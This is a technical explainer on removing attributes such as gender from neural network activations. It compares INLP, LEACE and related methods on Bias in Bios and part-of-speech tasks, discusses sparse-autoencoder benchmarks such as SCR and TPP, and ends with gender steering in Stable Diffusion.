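A probe may read information that the model's layers never use. For example, an activation might have two numbers, the first of which is higher for women than for men. A probe on the first number would predict gender accurately. But if every later layer multiplies that number by zero, the model's output can't depend on it. To find out whether the output depends on gender, a researcher has to remove gender from the activations and see what changes.

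Removing an attribute can change the predictions of a classifier trained on the activations or the language model's own output, and these changes support different conclusions. If an occupation classifier identifies fewer nurses after gender is removed, it was probably relying on gender. This does not show whether the language model relies on gender to choose its next word, because the model's later layers have not processed the altered activations.

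### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed removing an attribute by training probes for it and deleting whatever they use. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works like this for gender:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the activations, and call its weights w.
2. Delete the part of each activation a that lies along w, by replacing a with a − (w·a/‖w‖²)w.
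3. Train a new classifier on the altered activations and repeat, until no classifier does better than always guessing the more common gender.

After step 2, w·a is zero for every biography, so the classifier from step 1 gives them all the same label. A new classifier trained after the removal may still succeed. Suppose women's average activation exceeds men's by 2 in the first coordinate and by 1 in the second, but the second is so noisy that the first classifier gives it no weight. Deleting the first coordinate leaves the difference in the second, which the new classifier can use.

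On word vectors, ten rounds of removal reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at telling female-associated from male-associated words from 100% to 54.4%, and 35 rounds reduced it to 49.3%. When Ravfogel and colleagues instead deleted ten directions chosen by hand, such as "woman" minus "man", accuracy was still 80.7%. Gender is evidently spread over more directions than people would think to list.

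Each round deletes one direction, and later rounds can also remove information about occupation. In a set of nurses and surgeons, once the traces of pronouns are gone, the best remaining clue to gender may be occupation itself. The next classifier will use that clue, and the projection will delete it. For *Bias in Bios*, Ravfogel and colleagues trained each round's classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen occupation, because gender can remain readable among nurses even when it is hidden over the whole dataset, and fairness measures often apply within such groups. This should also preserve more information about occupation, because a classifier trained only on nurses can't use occupation to predict gender.

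### Making the average activations equal

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) shows that gender is hidden from linear probes if and only if women and men have the same average activation. Hidden means that no linear probe can do better than a constant guess, where "better" is a lower expected loss for any convex loss function, including the cross-entropy that logistic regression minimises.

One half of the proof covers the case where women and men have the same average activation. A linear probe's average score for a group is its score at that group's average activation, so both groups get the same average score. Individual scores still vary around that average, but under a convex loss this variation can't reduce the expected loss, so a constant score does at least as well. The other half covers the case where the average activations differ. A probe with a small weight along the difference then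 has a lower expected loss than the constant.

Many edits would make the averages equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the linear edit, apart from a constant shift, that changes the activations least. Let δ be women's average activation minus men's, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. For an attribute with two values, the formula reduces to

a′ = a − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(a − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)] δ.

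This method deletes one direction in one step. By comparison, Ravfogel and colleagues trained 300 classifiers to remove gender from BERT's 768-dimensional activations.

A two-number example shows how the methods differ. Suppose x₁ averages 1 for women and −1 for men, while x₂ averages 0 for both, so the difference in means is δ = (2, 0). The variance of x₁ is 2, that of x₂ is 1, and their covariance is 0.5.

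- Deleting the δ direction outright sets x₁ to 0.
- LEACE sets x₁ to 0.5x₂, which is the best linear guess at x₁ from x₂. The average squared change is 1.75 instead of 2.
- A gender probe's weights would be proportional to (1, −0.5), because x₂ helps the probe cancel noise in x₁. One round of INLP deletes that direction, after which the groups differ by 0.4 in x₁ and by 0.8 in x₂. A second round deletes everything.

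The direction in a probe's weights is not the direction along which the groups differ, so deleting the probe's direction can damage a coordinate unrelated to gender. Kumar and colleagues made a similar criticism in 2022. According to Belrose and colleagues, the 2022 work showed in theory and by experiment that INLP needlessly damages useful parts of the activation unrelated to the attribute.

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that even the crude deletion of δ hid gender in word vectors from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. Deleting δ also changed fewer of the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words.

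### What the guarantee leaves out

Equal averages hide gender only from linear probes. Suppose one coordinate is 0 for every man, −1 for half the women and 1 for the other half. The averages are equal, so LEACE would change nothing, but a probe that squares the coordinate would separate the groups perfectly. Even the linear rule "woman if above 0.5" would be right for 75% of people in a balanced sample. Logistic regression would not find that rule, because it minimises log loss instead of the number of errors.

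After 35 rounds of INLP on the word vectors, a neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, but a support vector machine with a radial kernel, which is also nonlinear, did no better than chance on the same vectors. A single nonlinear probe's failure to recover an attribute is therefore weak evidence that the attribute is gone.

*Shielded Representations* (2023) describes a version of INLP for this problem. It trains a neural network to predict the attribute, then moves each activation along the network's gradient towards its decision boundary. This handles networks like the one in the procedure. Belrose and colleagues doubt that any edit can block every nonlinear probe and leave the rest of the activation intact without detailed knowledge of how the data arose. Their extreme example is an activation that holds the attribute in encrypted form.

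The guarantee also covers only the data used to fit the edit. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates that on new data, the squared difference left between the averages grows with d/n, the number of dimensions divided by the number of fitting examples. For BERT and the 255,710 training biographies that Ravfogel and colleagues used, d/n is 0.003. For Pythia 6.9B and the vital-status passages, with 4,096 dimensions and 4,500 training passages, it would be about 0.9, so removing vital status from the model's activations for people outside the fitting data would be unreliable.

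### Results on *Bias in Bios*

The table below shows both methods' results on BERT's activations for *Bias in Bios*. The gap column gives the root mean square of the TPR gap over the 28 occupations, in percentage points. The last column gives the correlation across occupations between the TPR gap for women and the share of women.

| Method and input | Occupation accuracy, before and after | Gap, before and after | Correlation, before and after |
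|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, word counts | 78.2%, 80.1% | 20.3, 12.4 | 0.89, 0.67 |
| INLP, summed word vectors | 78.1%, 73.0% | 18.4, 8.9 | 0.90, 0.43 |
| INLP, BERT | 80.9%, 75.2% | 18.4, 9.5 | 0.88, 0.47 |
| LEACE, BERT | 79.3%, 77.3% | 19.8, 8.4 | 0.87, 0.39 |
| LEACE, BERT, refitted classifier | 79.3%, 78.1% | 19.8, 15.8 | not reported |

After LEACE, logistic regression could predict gender from BERT's activations only at chance. INLP left accuracy well above chance with a similarly small edit. For word vectors, INLP reduced the correlation to 0.43, while De-Arteaga and colleagues reached 0.71 by deleting names and pronouns from the text.

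The two LEACE rows use different occupation classifiers. The gap of 8.4 seems to be for the original classifier, applied to the altered activations. When Belrose and colleagues refitted the classifier to those activations, the gap rose most of the way back to its earlier size. Orgad and colleagues saw something similar when they added new classifiers to fine-tuned models.

A linear classifier can still bring back a gap because LEACE made the averages of women and men equal over the whole dataset, whereas the TPR gap compares them within one occupation, where female surgeons, for example, can still differ from male surgeons. INLP also refits the occupation classifier, yet its gap stayed at 9.5. Two likely reasons are that its gender classifiers were trained within occupations and that it deleted far more of the activation, which would also explain its lower occupation accuracy.

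### When gender and occupation go together

He and colleagues prove that the problem is unavoidable when the attribute is associated with the task. In a sample with equal numbers of nurses and surgeons, where women make up 91% of the nurses and 15% of the surgeons, 86% of the women are nurses, against 10% of the men. A fair score that tracked occupation alone, at 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons, would average 0.86 for women and 0.10 for men. Once the average activations are equal for women and men, every linear score has the same average for both groups, so none can match the fair score.

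Suppose a score still separates nurses from surgeons by 1 within each gender. Women's scores must then be 0.76 lower than the occupation alone would make them:

| | Score that tracks occupation alone | A possible score after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 1 | 0.24 |
| Male nurse | 1 | 1 |
| Female surgeon | 0 | −0.76 |
| Male surgeon | 0 | 0 |

A probe can now easily predict gender among nurses and among surgeons, but not over the whole sample. Occupation has also become harder to predict, because the most common kind of nurse and the most common kind of surgeon differ by only 0.24, and a little noise would mix them up.

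He and colleagues tested this on images. For 85 pairs of face attributes, they used LEACE to remove one attribute. In all four image models they used, the removed attribute was still detectable among images with the same value of the other. A check over the whole population became more misleading as the association between the two attributes grew stronger. Chest tubes also remained detectable within each diagnosis in chest X-rays, where a tube is about as strongly associated with a collapsed lung as gender is with occupation in the example.

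Their remedy is to equalise the averages within each task class but not overall. On the X-rays, this recovered most of the accuracy lost with LEACE, with a similar amount of leakage within each diagnosis. For biographies, it would mean equalising the averages for women and men separately within each occupation, such as nursing or surgery. The result would suit someone who wants a fair occupation classifier, but not an auditor who wants gender to be unreadable, because occupation would still reveal gender.

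Another method, SPLINCE, equalises the overall averages and preserves the activations' covariance with the task. The proof still applies, since any linear task signal that survives entails leakage within the classes. He and colleagues add that a retrained, unregularised linear classifier makes the same predictions after SPLINCE as after LEACE.

An earlier experiment on tweets shows that removing an attribute can lower accuracy much more when the attribute is associated with the label. Ravfogel and colleagues predicted sentiment while removing the writer's dialect, a stand-in for race. When dialect and sentiment were unrelated, accuracy fell from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the positive tweets came from one dialect group and 80% of the negative ones from the other, it fell from 84% to 67%. Losing the dialect shortcut should have lowered accuracy only to roughly 76%. The further nine-point drop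 suggests that the projections also deleted some information about sentiment, even though here too the dialect classifiers were trained within each sentiment class.

### The professor and nurse test

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) tests the removal of latents with a training set in which all the professors are male and all the nurses are female. A classifier that uses only gender is 100% accurate on this set, but 50% accurate on a balanced set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. LEACE can't repair the classifier using the training set, because removing the difference between women and men there would also remove the difference between nurses and professors.

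Suppose the classifier combines both kinds of evidence. Let g be 1 for men and −1 for women, and let o be 1 for professors and −1 for nurses. The classifier predicts "professor" if 2g + o is positive.

| | 2g + o | Answer | Answer from o alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male professor | 3 | professor | professor |
| Female nurse | −3 | nurse | nurse |
| Female professor | −1 | nurse (wrong) | professor |
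| Male nurse | 1 | professor (wrong) | nurse |

This classifier also scores 100% on the training set and 50% on the balanced one, but removing g would make it perfect. Those two scores therefore can't show that a classifier ignores occupation.

The SHIFT method does this with a sparse autoencoder and a person's judgement:

1. Train a linear classifier for occupation on the language model's activations, using the biased set.
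2. Find the latents that have the largest effect on the classifier's answer.
3. Have a person inspect what activates each of these latents and decide whether it is relevant to the occupation.
4. Set the irrelevant latents to zero and test the classifier on the balanced set.

For step 2, Marks and colleagues build a graph of the latents that affect the answer, called a sparse feature circuit. The method's main advantage is that the person in step 3 needs no gender labels or examples of male nurses. Marks and colleagues report that removing the latents this person judges irrelevant improves the classifier's generalisation. The altered classifier's accuracy should fall between that of the original and that of one trained on balanced data. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen latents would show whether the person's choices mattered.

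The person's judgement is also the method's weak point. A latent for "women" could reflect a midwife's gender or her patients' gender, and zeroing it would remove both. Latents can also fail to cover everything the classifier uses. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) presents circuits of this kind for a *Bias in Bios* classifier on Pythia-70M. The circuits include error terms, which are the parts of an activation that the autoencoder doesn't reproduce. Some error terms affect the classifier's answer, but people can't inspect them as they would latents.

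Removing only part of an attribute may seem to have no effect. If four latents each carry a quarter of the gender signal, zeroing one leaves 1.5g + o, and accuracy on the balanced set stays at 50%. Zeroing three leaves 0.5g + o, and accuracy rises to 100%.

### Spurious correlation removal

Karvonen and colleagues turned this test into a score for autoencoders, spurious correlation removal (SCR). A gender probe takes the place of the person. For each latent they estimate how much it contributes to the gender probe's answer, and they zero the latents with the largest contributions, in either direction. If latent i has the value z_i and the direction d_i, removing it subtracts z_i d_i from the activation. The score of a linear occupation classifier with weights w then changes by −z_i(d_i·w). The score for the autoencoder is

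SCR = (A_abl − A_base)/(A_oracle − A_base),

where A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy on the balanced set, A_abl is its accuracy after the removal, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the occupation. If these are 60%, 81% and 95%, the score is 21/35 = 0.6. A removal that does more harm than good gives a negative score.

The occupation pairs are professor and nurse, architect and journalist, surgeon and psychologist, and attorney and teacher. Karvonen and colleagues tried removing between 5 and 500 latents and focused on 20, few enough for a person to inspect. The Matryoshka design did best. They report that it led other designs by 30–40% on this score and on absorption.

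Most autoencoder designs did worse as the number of latents grew from 16,000 to 65,000. Removing 20 latents affects a smaller fraction of a larger autoencoder, but the decline persisted when the researchers removed more. They suspect feature splitting, which would spread gender over more latents. The Matryoshka and standard ReLU autoencoders improved with size, although the ReLU ones started from the lowest scores.

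SCR needs more supervision than SHIFT because it requires a gender probe trained on data in which gender and occupation vary separately. It also leaves the autoencoder's reconstruction error in the activation, so any gender information the autoencoder failed to capture remains and lowers the score, as it should.

### Targeted probe perturbation

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) needs only a set of categories, such as accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker, whereas the professor and nurse test needs two associated attributes. Karvonen and colleagues train a probe for each category, find the latents that contribute most to each probe, and zero one group of latents at a time. If the latents for "attorney" are specific to that category, zeroing them should make the attorney probe less accurate without affecting the others.

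Let A_j be the normal accuracy of the probe for category j, and A_ij its accuracy after removing the latents for category i. The published formula is the average of A_ij − A_j over cases with i = j, minus its average over cases with i ≠ j. That gives a good autoencoder a negative score, although the paper treats high scores as good, so the sign is presumably reversed:

TPP = mean over i = j of (A_j − A_ij) − mean over i ≠ j of (A_j − A_ij).

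Here is an invented example with three of the occupations:

| Latents removed | Accountant probe | Architect probe | Attorney probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Accountant | 70% | 94% | 90% |
| Architect | 94% | 65% | 95% |
| Attorney | 91% | 95% | 75% |

The three probes lose 25, 30 and 20 points of accuracy when their own latents are removed, an average of 25. The six losses from removing another probe's latents average 1.8 points, so TPP is 23.2 points, or about 0.23. The accountant and attorney latents overlap slightly, perhaps because both respond to business vocabulary.

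Autoencoders with more than 400 latents active at each token, well above the usual range, scored better on TPP but not on SCR. More awkwardly, autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of Pythia-1B scored higher on TPP than those trained on the real model, although the real model's autoencoders did better on SCR.

Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing TPP across models, because probes on the random model start from a lower accuracy. But a lower starting accuracy leaves less to lose, which should reduce TPP. A more likely explanation for the random model's score is that latents from random models tend to respond to single words, as Heap and colleagues found. Words such as "dental" and "audit" are easy to remove separately, so an autoencoder can score well on TPP by separating words without separating anything more abstract.

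Karvonen and colleagues compute both scores from stored activations without running the rest of the language model. The scores measure how well latents isolate the information a classifier uses, but not whether the language model uses that information.

### Removing an attribute while the model runs

Amnesic probing applies the same kind of test to the model's own output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (*Amnesic Probing*, 2020) removed a property from a hidden state and measured how much the model's prediction changed. If the model uses the property, its predictions should get worse without it. They studied grammatical properties such as part of speech in BERT and found that a high probing score does not mean the model uses the property to predict words.

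Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment, removing the property at one layer at a time and letting the later layers run:

| | INLP | LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions removed | 360 | 17 |
| Layer where removal hurt BERT most | 6 | 11 |

The two methods point to different layers where part of speech matters. Since INLP deleted almost half of BERT's 768 dimensions, its effect at layer 6 could come from losing other information. If the LEACE result is right, the model doesn't depend on part of speech most in the earlier layers, where it is easiest to probe.

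Removal at one layer also has a loophole, because later layers can compute the attribute again. Suppose a researcher removes gender at the surname in "Marta Ellingsen". The next layer's attention can fetch it again from "Marta". Belrose and colleagues therefore also removed part of speech at every layer and token. They fit LEACE at the first layer, pass the altered activations on, fit it again at the second, and so on. (They call this "concept scrubbing", which is unrelated to scrubbing names from a biography.) The table gives the models' prediction error in bits per byte of text, where lower is better:

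| | LLaMA 7B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Random directions removed | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Part of speech removed with LEACE | 1.73 | 3.57 |
| Part of speech removed with SAL | 3.24 | 4.17 |
| Guessing from word frequency alone | 2.90 | 2.66 |

SAL is an older method that also makes the averages equal but ignores correlations between coordinates. Both methods remove all linear information about part of speech, so SAL's larger effect must come from other damage. Belrose and colleagues point out that they would have overestimated how much the models depend on part of speech if they had used only SAL.

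The same doubt applies to LEACE, at least for Pythia. After the removal, Pythia 6.9B predicted text worse than a table of word frequencies would. Losing information about which words are nouns can hardly explain that by itself. The edits probably pushed the activations outside the range that occurred in training, and the errors built up over the layers. The random control doesn't rule this out, because a few random directions usually account for little of the variation in the activations, so deleting them is a much smaller change.

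Belrose and colleagues ask for tests on narrower attributes, and attributes of people would be suitable. To test whether a model uses gender to choose pronouns, one could take passages that end just before a pronoun, remove gender at every token and layer, and record the log-odds of "she" against "he". If the log-odds move towards zero while predictions of unrelated words stay the same, the model uses the removed information to choose pronouns. The same removal could leave its answers about the person's occupation unchanged. A control should remove another attribute whose group averages are equally far apart, so that the edits are of similar size.

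A null result would be harder to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues saw almost no effect from ablating single neurons, but other neurons may have compensated for the loss. Removing every linear trace of the attribute avoids this problem, but the model could still use a nonlinear trace.

### Steering image generation with biographies

Wu and colleagues used gender directions from *Bias in Bios* to change the pictures made by Stable Diffusion, an image generator guided by a text encoder's activations for the prompt. They ran the biographies through the encoder and trained a sparse autoencoder on the resulting activations. For each occupation, they subtracted women's average latent values from men's. When a prompt named that occupation, they subtracted a small multiple of this difference from the activation at the job title. For jobs outside the dataset, they used a weighted average of the directions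 for its 28 occupations.

Wu and colleagues tested prompts such as "a photo of a person who works as a nurse" for 83 jobs, with ten images each, and used another model to classify the gender of the person shown. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the more common gender's average share of a job's images fell from 85.18% to 83.49%, a difference of about 14 of the 830 images. Choosing gender at random with equal odds would give an average of about 62%, because ten images rarely split evenly. In the larger SDXL model, the share fell by more than six points, but the Inception Score, a measure of image quality and variety, also fell, from 13.79 to 10.25. They nevertheless describe the reduction in bias as substantial and the quality as preserved.

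The method may partly explain the small effect. As described, the shift always runs from men towards women, which should reduce the imbalance for plumbers but increase it for nurses. The shift is also constant for each job, so it moves the activations without erasing the information about gender.

The paper's comparison gives mixed evidence that the gender direction matters. One variant replaced the difference between women's and men's latents for each job with their average, which gives a direction for the job more than for gender. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, this variant lowered the share of the more common gender by only 0.24 points, compared with 1.69 for the gender direction. The variant did slightly better in version 1.5, with a share of 81.52% against 81.93%, and slightly worse in version 2.1, with 82.77% against 82.53%. These last two differences are about three and two images out of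 830. In all three versions, the variant more often produced the wrong gender when the prompt specified one.
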